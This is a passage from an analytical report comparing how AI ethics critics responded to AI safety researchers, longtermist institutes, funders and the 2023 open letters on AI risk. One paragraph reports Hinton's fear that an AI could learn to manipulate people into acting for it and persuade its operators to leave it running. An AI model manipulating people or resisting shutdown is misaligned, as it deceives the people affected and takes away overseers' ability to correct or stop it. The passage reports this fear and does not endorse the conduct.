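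Gebru treated Geoffrey Hinton similarly. She said he had not originally belonged to the bundle, but his student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, and AI researchers like Hinton had since merged with people who held these beliefs. She also complained that Hinton had told CNN her concerns about language models were minuscule compared with his.

Gebru's regret seems to have come from knowing Bengio and from how late he and Hinton changed their minds, rather than from their university posts. Bostrom held an Oxford post throughout, and neither critic expressed any regret about him.

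### Is TESCREAL one ideology?

The most detailed objection in the pro-effective-altruist press was Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan thinks the acronym identifies something real. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI causes deaths, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thinks building it will kill everyone, but both assume that the technology will soon transform the world and that minds descended from ours could spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but share a belief in elections and free speech.

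Brennan objects that Torres treats assumptions behind a debate as a creed that everyone in it accepts. An effective altruist may be convinced that AI is dangerous but have no interest in becoming posthuman. In that case, readers learn little about that person's beliefs from their inclusion in the bundle.

Gebru had already given part of her answer at the Truthdig event, where she said that she and Torres had made a single acronym because the people concerned went to the same conferences and took part in one another's movements. That overlap is a good reason to study them together as a social network, but a weaker reason to attribute the worst belief in the network to each member, as Gebru came close to doing with Bengio.

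Torres also thought the ideas were dangerous for another reason. While reading about utopian movements that turned violent, Torres noticed that many had combined a vision of paradise with the view that the best outcome justifies the means. Longtermism seemed to contain both. If trillions of future lives depend on getting AI right, almost any harm to people alive today could look small. Torres quoted Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

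Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on such conclusions. The activities Torres objects to are mostly fundraising, advising governments and courting influential people, which every social movement does. Philosophers in general discuss repugnant thought experiments, and longtermists often treat those that justify killing for a tiny reduction in risk as paradoxes to solve. Bankman-Fried committed an enormous fraud, but Brennan says effective altruists universally condemned it.

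Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. If AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in the next thirty years, the expected loss would be 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive, and preventing it would be urgent even for someone who gave future generations no weight. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be 8 lives, and only the huge number of possible future people could make preventing it a priority. Torres's objection applies to the second case, while most people who worry about AI believe something closer to the first. They could be wrong, and critics such as Bender and Hanna doubt that anyone can estimate the chance.

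The TESCREAL paper is hostile criticism by the definitions used here, whether or not it is accurate, because its central purpose is to present a set of beliefs as dangerous and to trace them to a discredited movement. Its claims about money, testing and the history of transhumanism can be checked, so I would not call it merely an insult.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is a useful test case because it was part of a university and received the movement's funding. If a university post protected researchers from this kind of criticism, Bostrom and his colleagues should have faced less of it.

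The institutes did not benefit much from their university ties. At the Truthdig event, Torres called Bostrom an Oxford philosopher and a neo-eugenicist in the same phrase, and pointed out that his institute had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Torres mentioned Oxford to show how far the ideas had reached, not as a reason to take them seriously.

The harshest criticism followed the discovery of a 1996 email to the Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published an apology in January 2023. Torres responded that month in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, arguing that if powerful people in rich countries put longtermism into practice, the result would be "more or less indistinguishable" from what the old eugenicists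 wanted, with less liberty, more inequality and a more entrenched white supremacy.

The email is good evidence of what Bostrom once thought, but not of what would happen if governments adopted longtermism. Torres's prediction needs a separate argument, because a longtermist could favour vaccines and arms control without caring who has children. The email is also no evidence about the institute's other researchers, most of whom had no connection with the mailing list.

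Other critics focused on Bostrom's funders. In *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes*, the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on human genetic technology, objected that the same donors, including Open Philanthropy, were supporting both existential-risk philosophers like Bostrom and startups trying to make human eggs and sperm in the laboratory. The startups advertised help for infertile and same-sex couples, but the group feared that the technique would allow people to select and edit embryos on a large scale. Bostrom had written about embryo selection, which connected his own work to this concern.

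The institute closed on 16 April 2024, coincidentally two days after the journal First Monday published the TESCREAL paper. The institute blamed administrative friction. By its account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The freeze began well before the email came to light, so critics probably did not cause the closure, though they may have made the university less inclined to reverse it.

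Some coverage of the closure nevertheless adopted the critics' terms. The Observer's article that month put Torres's phrase "eugenics on steroids" in its headline. By then the institute was closely associated with Bostrom, and the researchers who had worked there on AI governance or biosecurity shared its reputation.

Critics treated Bostrom and Russell very differently, although both held posts at leading universities and Open Philanthropy funded both their centres. These shared circumstances cannot explain the difference, which more likely comes from what each man had written. Their disciplines may also have mattered, since Russell was an eminent computer scientist and Bostrom was a philosopher writing about other people's technology.

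### MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the forums

MIRI was not affiliated with a university, so critics wrote about its founder and donors. Globaia lists it under rationalism and longtermism, and names Dustin Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin among its top contributors. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name that made the singularitarian label harder to avoid.

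Torres's favourite example of Yudkowsky's reasoning is a thought experiment he posted on LessWrong, which asks whether it is worse to torture one person for fifty years or to give an unimaginably large number of people a barely noticeable irritation in the eye. Yudkowsky concluded that the torture was the lesser evil, because enough tiny harms add up to outweigh it. Torres thinks this shows how alienated the community's thinking is. The example does show where strictly adding up harms can lead, but it has no bearing on whether Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control.

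Torres has also criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even nuclear powers. Brennan answers that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that the moratorium Torres favours would also need enforcement. Both sides make substantive arguments here because they are disputing a policy.

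Critics of the Center for AI Safety focused less on the organisation than on its May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Torres responded that extinction would affect the elite directly, "which is why they care about mitigating risks", according to an edited quotation in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023). Torres added that smaller disasters that harmed marginalised people did not get such signatures. This response combines the distraction argument with a hostile claim about the signatories' motives, which applied to the professors who signed as much as to the executives.

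Criticism of the centre's funding was less direct. According to Globaia's summary, the TESCREAL paper reports that Open Philanthropy gave the centre $5.16 million and that its director advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Globaia's list of grants names xAI as the recipient, although the explanation beneath it names the centre. The error is Globaia's, but it shows how easily a series of associations can be misreported as a payment.

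Other ethics writers discussed the same statement without attacking the centre. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes it beside DeepMind's stated aim of solving intelligence, to show that talk of AGI is about both existing technologies and ones people hope to build.

Gebru was scornful of the forums' culture. At the Truthdig event she said rationalism amounted to "let's act like robots", and that rationalists wanted to remove emotion from decisions even though they were among the most emotional people she talked to. She said she cared about them because they had come to control much of the funding, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Ten years earlier, she said, AI researchers had laughed at such people and she could avoid them.

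### How the community recruits and produces knowledge

The special issue of *First Monday* that carried the TESCREAL paper also included a calmer study of the same community. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examined how people enter AI safety and how its members decide what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and her co-authors worked at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

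They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens:

| Site | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Newcomers meet the ideas, find like-minded people and choose jobs |
| AI forecasting | Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be |
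| Safety research | Members turn their concerns into technical problems |
| Prize competitions | Sponsors pay for answers to questions they have chosen |

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. She takes a job building large language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her career choices also influences how companies, universities, journalists and politicians think about AI.

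Ahmed and colleagues worry that the steps reinforce one another. The forum that interests the student in the problem also publishes the research, and donors who share its assumptions pay for prizes and jobs. Someone who doubted those assumptions would probably drop out early, so agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence for them than it looks. No single step is sinister, and Ahmed and colleagues do not suggest that anyone deceived the student.

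Ahmed and colleagues do not treat a university post as a sign of independence. They write that academic research groups, like companies and nonprofits, have begun to attract large donations, and that members of the AI safety community now work throughout academia, industry and policy organisations. Open Philanthropy had hoped for much the same process when it funded the centre at Berkeley.

Gebru made a similar complaint about campus money at the Truthdig event, when she recommended a Washington Post article on effective altruists' spending at Stanford. She did not name any professor who had received the money.

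The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues say they will not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and shared values, and students who dislike those values presumably leave too. A description of one field can't show that AI safety is more closed, though it may well be, especially given how much of its work appears on its own forums.

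Some people sympathetic to AI safety share this worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field escaped academia's baggage by building its own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, the few comments were mostly about the length of its paragraphs. One reader complained that he couldn't find the main point.

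Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, thought it mattered to publish outside computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their view that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. However, FAccT published "Stochastic Parrots", so the limits are not absolute.

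### AlgorithmWatch on longtermism

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, mentions funders in its criticism, but its argument does not depend on them. Its 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accepts that AI carries long-term risks and that future people matter, but objects to the reasoning that longtermists and effective altruists use to rank those risks.

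Müller and Spielkamp first accuse them of technological determinism, or treating superintelligence as inevitable rather than as something people could decide against. The charge fits Sam Altman, who said OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Müller and Spielkamp cite Yudkowsky as a pessimistic example, but the charge fits him badly. The article they cite calls for shutting down AI development, which nobody would demand if they thought it was unstoppable.

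Their second objection is to false precision. Like Bender and Hanna, they distrust estimates of extinction risk that rest on personal judgment. They say that multiplying such an estimate by the number of possible future lives makes the risk outweigh every present concern. Müller and Spielkamp add that the method may favour dangers with short, simple causes. Human rights abuses, for example, could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against a threat to civilisation, but that chain is hard to model. They admit that showing such a bias would take further research.

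They also think the mathematics only looks neutral. People who believe in rights think it is wrong to violate them even for a large benefit to others. Once a calculation turns every wrong into a quantity, a large enough benefit can outweigh any of them, so the calculation assumes from the start that the rights-based view is false. This is a strong objection to longtermism in its strictest form. Safety researchers can accept it and still work on AI because, as Brennan argues, a large risk to people now alive would matter on either view.

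Funding is a secondary part of Müller and Spielkamp's argument. They write that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, citing a LessWrong post. They also report that its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access, but they give no example of a law or speech it changed.

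They come closest to hostility when they write that longtermist ethics "conveniently" focuses on risks that do not threaten companies' business, but even then they are explaining why the ideas appeal to companies more than accusing philosophers of writing to please companies. They call MacAskill a highly influential longtermist philosopher and discuss his and Ord's academic papers without mentioning Oxford. They do not discuss Russell or CHAI.

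The record for these targets differs from Russell's mainly in how often critics brought up money and movements:

| Target and critic | University post | Funders or movement | Type of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and his institute; Gebru and Torres | Mentioned, as a sign of influence | Both, at length | Mostly hostile, with substantive objections to longtermism |
| Bostrom; Center for Genetics and Society | He appears as a philosopher | Open Philanthropy | Substantive on embryo selection, with criticism by association |
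| Bengio and Hinton; Gebru | Bengio's Turing Award mentioned | The movement, not their funders | Hostile, though partly regretful |
| MIRI and Yudkowsky; Gebru and Torres | None | Both | Mixed |
| Center for AI Safety; Torres | None | Open Philanthropy, in the TESCREAL paper | Mixed |
| Forums and campus groups; Ahmed and colleagues | Universities appear as part of the community | Both | Substantive |
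| MacAskill and Ord; Müller and Spielkamp | Not mentioned | Both | Substantive |

Gebru and Torres account for most of the hostile entries. Ahmed and colleagues, and Müller and Spielkamp, wrote about the same donors and movements after the FTX collapse without making personal attacks.

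## Open letters signed by professors and funded organisations alike

Critics may have treated Russell and Bostrom differently because the two men wrote different things. Open letters partly remove this difficulty. In 2023, university professors, technology executives and heads of donor-funded organisations signed the same short letters, and ethics critics responded within days. If academic standing earned people gentler treatment, critics should have been gentler toward the professors who signed.

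Open letters signed by both groups are an imperfect way to compare critics' responses to the two. An organisation drafts the letter and the professors only sign it, so critics have reason to hold the organisation more responsible for the wording. Critics also tend to respond to the whole letter or its most famous signatories, and rarely distinguish signatories by employer.

### The pause letter

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. During the pause, the laboratories were to agree on safety protocols that independent experts would audit, and to work with governments on regulation. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) states that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of existing products.

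*FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a copy of the letter on the EA Forum, lists Bengio, Russell, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and people from two AI companies among the signatories. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March, and there were over 50,000 within two months. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the early signatures included fake ones for Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the institute then began to verify names.

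Musk's money drew attention at once. Reuters first called his foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. PC Gamer reported that the foundation gave about $4.2 million in 2021 and was the largest listed donor, though Buterin's gift that year was larger.

The first work the letter cites is "Stochastic Parrots", to support the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected on Twitter. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes her as agreeing that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denying that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was building one. She pointed out that the concerns in her paper were about people using language models to concentrate power and reproduce oppression,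 and about damage to public information and the environment, not about AI being too powerful.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people "just means we claim they’re endorsing that sentence", not the letter, according to DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. This is a fair account of how citation works, but it doesn't help much here, because the sentence was about human-competitive intelligence. "Stochastic Parrots" supports the claim that language models can harm society, but not that they rival human intelligence, an idea Bender has spent years disputing.

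### "Not surprised" and "dismayed"

"Stochastic Parrots" listed four authors: Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major. On 31 March they published a joint reply through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They accused the Future of Life Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" that steered public debate toward imaginary minds. They wrote that companies were meanwhile exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming more concentrated.

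Gebru and her co-authors were "not surprised" to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation, which they associated with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. But they were "dismayed" by the number of computing professionals who had signed it and by the favourable press coverage.

The critics' dismay suggests that they respected the signatories and had expected better of them. They had already made up their minds about the institute, but they seem to have regarded the signatories as colleagues who should have known not to sign. This is unusually direct evidence that critics judged an organisation and individual researchers differently over the same words. It gives only limited support to the idea that a university post softened criticism, because "computing professionals" includes company engineers as well as professors, and because the institute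 wrote the letter while the professionals only endorsed it.

The critics were harsher when they mentioned academics directly. The institute had written that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her co-authors agreed, but added that academics enjoying an "AI summer" should not make these decisions either, because they were "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". They wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, such as migrants at digitally monitored borders, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies had taken.

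The remark about academics counts as hostile under this report's definitions because it questions the independence of a whole group. It may still be accurate for much of computer science, where technology companies fund a lot of university research, but the reply includes no figures. The critics evidently did not think a university post guaranteed independence. They did not mention effective-altruist donors to universities. The only professor they named was Bengio, whose Turing Award they mentioned in the same sentence that described Musk as "one of the world's richest men".

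Much of the reply is substantive. It argues that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" make people think somebody is behind machine-generated text, so they trust the text too readily and blame the system for harm that its builders caused. This objection would apply to anyone who used those phrases.

The two sides also agreed on several policies. Gebru and her co-authors endorsed the institute's call for watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real media, which they said they had proposed themselves in 2021. They agreed that it was time to act and did not argue that a pause would do harm. But they objected that the institute treated the race toward larger models as inevitable and left people to choose only its speed, when companies were driving it for profit. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and model designs and to answer for what their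 products did. The independent auditors the institute proposed would have needed much of the same documentation.

Two of the critics' complaints went too far. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, but its drafters had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, a worry close to the critics' own about synthetic media. They also objected in a footnote that the letter called eugenics only "potentially catastrophic". The Future of Life Institute had listed it with human cloning and gain-of-function research as examples of technologies that society had paused, so the drafters were citing eugenics as something people were right to stop. "Potentially" was still a careless word for a practice that had ruined many lives, and the critics had reason to add that eugenics has not entirely stopped.

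Other critics linked the letter to longtermism more loosely. An article in The Conversation defined longtermism as the belief that AI threatens humanity's future because it could become an out-of-control superintelligence. By that definition, everyone who shared the letter's fear was a longtermist, whatever they thought about future generations. The article made a better point about attention in Canada, where artists and civil liberties organisations had written two letters about AI governance that received much less notice. This is a concrete example of a famous letter overshadowing others, though the Canadian letters might not have received more notice without it.

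Torres told Popular Science that longtermists had created the problem they now feared. The TESCREAL paper took up this argument the following year. The argument fits Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, better than it fits Russell, who has criticised how the industry builds AI since before the letter.

### What the early signatories believed

In *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. They wrote the paper for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed.

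Very few of the interviewed signatories had signed because they expected a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but recognised that the main signatories would attract public attention. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average he agreed with this one.

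Some signatories hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, since a laboratory that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. Others wanted regulators to act, or the public to learn how little anyone understood about these systems. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter had given companies "some cover" and had probably slowed them a little, but he admitted it was impossible to know.

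Their worries about disinformation, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies overlapped a good deal with those of the critics who had replied to the letter. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that content moderators in poor countries were poorly paid and lacked psychological support. He also thought it absurd to build ever more complex AI during a climate emergency, a concern few other signatories raised. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception, and argued that even a 1 percent chance of human extinction would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

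These answers show that a signature was poor evidence of longtermism. The joint reply had been careful on this point, applying the word to the institute and its preoccupations and never to the signatories. But the answers may also justify the dismay expressed in the reply. Struckman and Kupiec note that expert signatures gave the letter much of its credibility. A professor who signs a text despite disagreeing with almost every line lends his reputation to those lines, and readers cannot know about his reservations.

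The sample is a weak guide to the signatories as a whole, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that it is very small and biased. About three-quarters of the people who received an email contributed nothing. The rest answered in the weeks after critics had attacked the letter, when they had some reason to distance themselves from the institute, and they approved how the students presented their views. Still, it would be odd for signatories to pretend they had mostly disagreed with the letter when they signed it, because that doesn't flatter them.

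### Hinton and his former colleagues

In early May 2023, Hinton left Google after a decade there to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The criticism he received was more personal than anything in the reviews of Russell's book.

Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru before the company forced them both out. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he was in a position of power, especially after Gebru's removal in 2020. She called it a "privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and the abuse of women online "to worry about something farther off".

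In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Meredith Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". Whittaker had helped organise Google employees against a contract for military drone software. She said she had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies or heard any support from him when Google hired a firm to resist the organisers. In her view, people who stayed silent while the company punished others for raising concerns were tacitly endorsing the punishment. Google says Whittaker chose to leave, and Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

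Hinton said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that she heard a man with millions of dollars and stakes in AI startups, unaffected by present harms, who feared a world in which "men like me would not be the most powerful entities". Her reply is hostile because it attributes a motive to Hinton with no evidence beyond his wealth and sex. Her complaint about his conduct at Google is different, since former colleagues could confirm or deny it.

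Gebru made a similar complaint in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), saying that Hinton was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. Hinton replied to the magazine that he had not interacted with Gebru at Google, and that he decided not to comment publicly because colleagues he trusted had conflicting views of the matter. He stood by his view that the possibility of machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he added that these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

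His reply explains his silence about Gebru but does not address Whittaker's charge that he stayed away from the earlier protests. He may have disagreed with them or thought they were none of his business. Either way, his conduct as a colleague has no bearing on whether he is right about AI.

Whittaker also disputed the warning itself. She saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and she pointed out that people can still unplug the servers. But Hinton's fear did not depend on consciousness. He told a conference at MIT that machines would learn to manipulate people from everything humans had written, including Machiavelli's works, and could get people to "pull levers" for them. Such a machine might persuade its operators to leave it running. Whittaker's stronger argument was that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves, which is true however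 capable the machines become.

Gebru made the same point more generally, without naming Hinton, in The Guardian's *There was all sorts of toxic behaviour* (2023). She said that talk of an AI takeover "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", which lets those humans avoid responsibility. Before she joined Google in 2018, she had written on Facebook that she worried about groupthink and arrogance in the AI community, not about machines taking over the world. Her disagreement with Hinton therefore predates any grievance over his silence.

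Hinton's eminence was part of what annoyed his critics. It won him a front-page story in the New York Times, which reminded other researchers that they had never received such coverage. Whittaker said that women, particularly women of colour, had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI and had been easy to ignore until the public could hear those concerns "from the father". Hinton is nicknamed the "godfather of AI".

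Bengio gave warnings similar to Hinton's in the same month and told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though he thought it unhelpful simply to say that everyone was doomed. Unlike Hinton, he had never taken a job with a large technology company. He had also talked for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. Neither Mitchell nor Whittaker criticised him in these interviews, and Gebru's remarks about him that summer were partly regretful.

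Hinton's years at Google probably explain the difference, since the most personal complaints were about what he did there. Both men were professors, so their titles cannot explain it. But reporters were also asking the critics about Hinton and not about Bengio, who had received less coverage, so the lack of criticism of Bengio in two articles is weak evidence that critics respected him more.

### One sentence about extinction

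On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Hinton and Bengio first, then the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also mentions philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars and climate scientists. Russell signed as well.

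Bender responded immediately. In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she said that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, such as data theft and wasteful energy use, and that people should unmask them as the characters do in Scooby-Doo. In another tweet, quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), she wrote that people should be concerned about the harm corporations were doing, not about "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

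In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she called the statement a "media stunt" that seemed to serve two purposes, making the companies' technology look more powerful than it was and drawing attention away from the harm they were doing. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, likewise thought that companies such as OpenAI were steering the public away from questions about consent, legality and false information. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

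These accusations are hostile because they concern motive, but they are plausible for some signatories. A week earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union over its planned AI law. A company that wants to avoid rules about its current products could benefit from a debate about its future ones. The accusations don't fit Russell, who had no chatbot to advertise, or the philosophers and climate scientists. Vice nevertheless described the statement as the work of "the exact same people" who were profiting from AI.

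The critics criticised the executives, whose motives were easier to guess, and ignored the other signatories. They neither accused the professors of dishonesty nor explained why the professors had signed. The professors avoided personal attack in this case, but nobody credited them with independence, and a reader of the coverage could easily have missed that they had signed.

In these remarks, Bender, Luccioni and Baker did not mention the Center for AI Safety's donors or effective altruism. Two months earlier, critics had made longtermism one of their main charges against the Future of Life Institute. The change is probably because several heads of AI companies had now signed, and they were much more visible targets than a small nonprofit. The statement was also a single sentence about extinction, so it contained little ideology for critics to quote.

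Deborah Raji made a substantive objection that would apply to any signatory. She asked on Twitter why something had to be an "existential risk" to matter, and why people preferred to save the world when they could "just help the next person". Vice also quoted Luccioni as saying it was misleading to put AI on the same level as climate change and pandemics, which were already hurting millions. However, the statement does not mention climate change. It does mention nuclear war, which has killed nobody since 1945 but which most people still think governments should work hard to prevent.

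Some responses were milder. Kriti Sharma of Thomson Reuters, who founded the organisation AI for Good, told Fortune that the signatories were right to recognise the potential risks. In an essay that day, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff accused the companies of bluffing, but when Popular Science asked him for a comment as short as the statement, he wrote, "They mean well. Most of them."

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered the distraction argument in Popular Science by saying that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is over how to divide attention between present harms and future risks.

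A later EA Forum post, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, looked for evidence that fear of extinction had taken anything away from work on present harms. It considered government policies, how often people searched for the two subjects, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, funding for organisations that work on present harms, and the example of environmentalism. It concluded that there had probably been no such loss so far, though it found none of the five kinds of evidence conclusive.

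The comparison is difficult because interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT. An ethics advocate could have gained followers in 2023, but fewer than she would have without the extinction statement. The post still poses some challenge to critics, who had asserted that attention was being diverted but had seldom tried to measure it. Its author would have preferred both sides to argue about how likely and how serious the dangers are, since agreeing on that would mostly settle the question of distraction.

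### Statements since 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. The condition about public support partly addresses the 2023 complaint that the people AI affects had no say. The accusation that signatories were advertising their own products is hard to reconcile with a proposal to ban the most powerful ones.

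It is less clear how AI ethics critics received this statement, or two texts that followed in 2026. These were a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a September paper by Hinton, Bengio and scientists from AI laboratories on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research would build better successors ever faster. The paper more closely resembles the letters of 2023, because professors and company scientists again put their names to the same text. Critics who think that laboratories gain from exaggerating the power of AI could raise that objection again, but they would have to decide whether it also applies to the university co-authors.

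## Where ethics critics and safety researchers worked together

Cooperation is also evidence of how AI ethics critics regarded safety researchers, because people seldom put their names on work they consider illegitimate. A critic who joins Russell's committee or helps write a report under Bengio probably thinks the project is worthwhile, even if she has criticized its premises. If critics worked with professors but refused to work with donor-funded nonprofits, academic standing would be one plausible reason.

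People may also accept invitations for the fee or the audience, or in order to disagree. In July 2025 Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva. The summit is not a safety event, but her talk shows that a speaker can appear at an event without endorsing it. According to Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she argued that companies selling "AI-powered" products often rely on human labour, and that algorithms that allocate welfare harm marginalised people even when developers follow best practice. The talk's title described AI for social good as "the new face of technosolutionism". Hours before she spoke, the organisers asked her to change the content of her slides, which Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, describes as censorship.

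Giving a talk commits a speaker to very little, but she commits to more by joining a body that shapes an organisation's policy, or by writing part of a joint text, because she has to answer for what the text says.

### An association with both words in its name

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most deliberate attempt to bring the two fields together. CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, traces it to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Cooperation between governments stalled afterwards, and in May 2024 a steering committee under Russell began work on a "global civil-society voice" for safe and ethical AI. The association became a nonprofit in November 2024, with Russell as president.

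The association aims for AI that is "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", and tries to shape policy and support research. The word "guaranteed" reflects the approach of Russell, who has long wanted mathematical proof that a machine will behave well. Many ethics researchers would doubt that anyone can guarantee ethical behaviour. Dobbe and his colleagues had argued that people often have no agreed standard of safety or fairness, and a proof of either would need one.

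Much of the association's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. A grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), lists $1,850,000 for general support, and a second notice with the same title (2026) lists another $1,950,000. The two grants total $3.8 million, but the association's full budget is not obvious from public sources.

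By the definitions used in this report, the association is philanthropically funded and not academically based, even though Russell, a Berkeley professor, leads it. An ethics researcher who joined was cooperating with both Russell and a donor-backed nonprofit, so her decision does not show which of them she trusted. She may not have known about the funding, because the institute first published notice of it on 1 February 2025, five days before the association's first conference. By then the speakers had presumably already accepted.

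### Paris, February 2025

The conference took place on 6 and 7 February at the headquarters of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, just before a government summit on AI in the same city. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

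ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that took part, lists ten main speakers. Five came from the safety side (Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Tegmark and Anca Dragan, by then head of AI safety at Google DeepMind) and two from the ethics side (Kate Crawford and Margaret Mitchell). The others were the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the journalist Maria Ressa and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

Mitchell's presence is more surprising than Crawford's. She had co-signed the 2023 reply that accused the Future of Life Institute of fearmongering, and Tegmark is the institute's president. Hinton's silence at Google had also upset her. Crawford had already spoken at the institute's Asilomar conference in 2017, a few months after criticising Musk and Bostrom in the New York Times.

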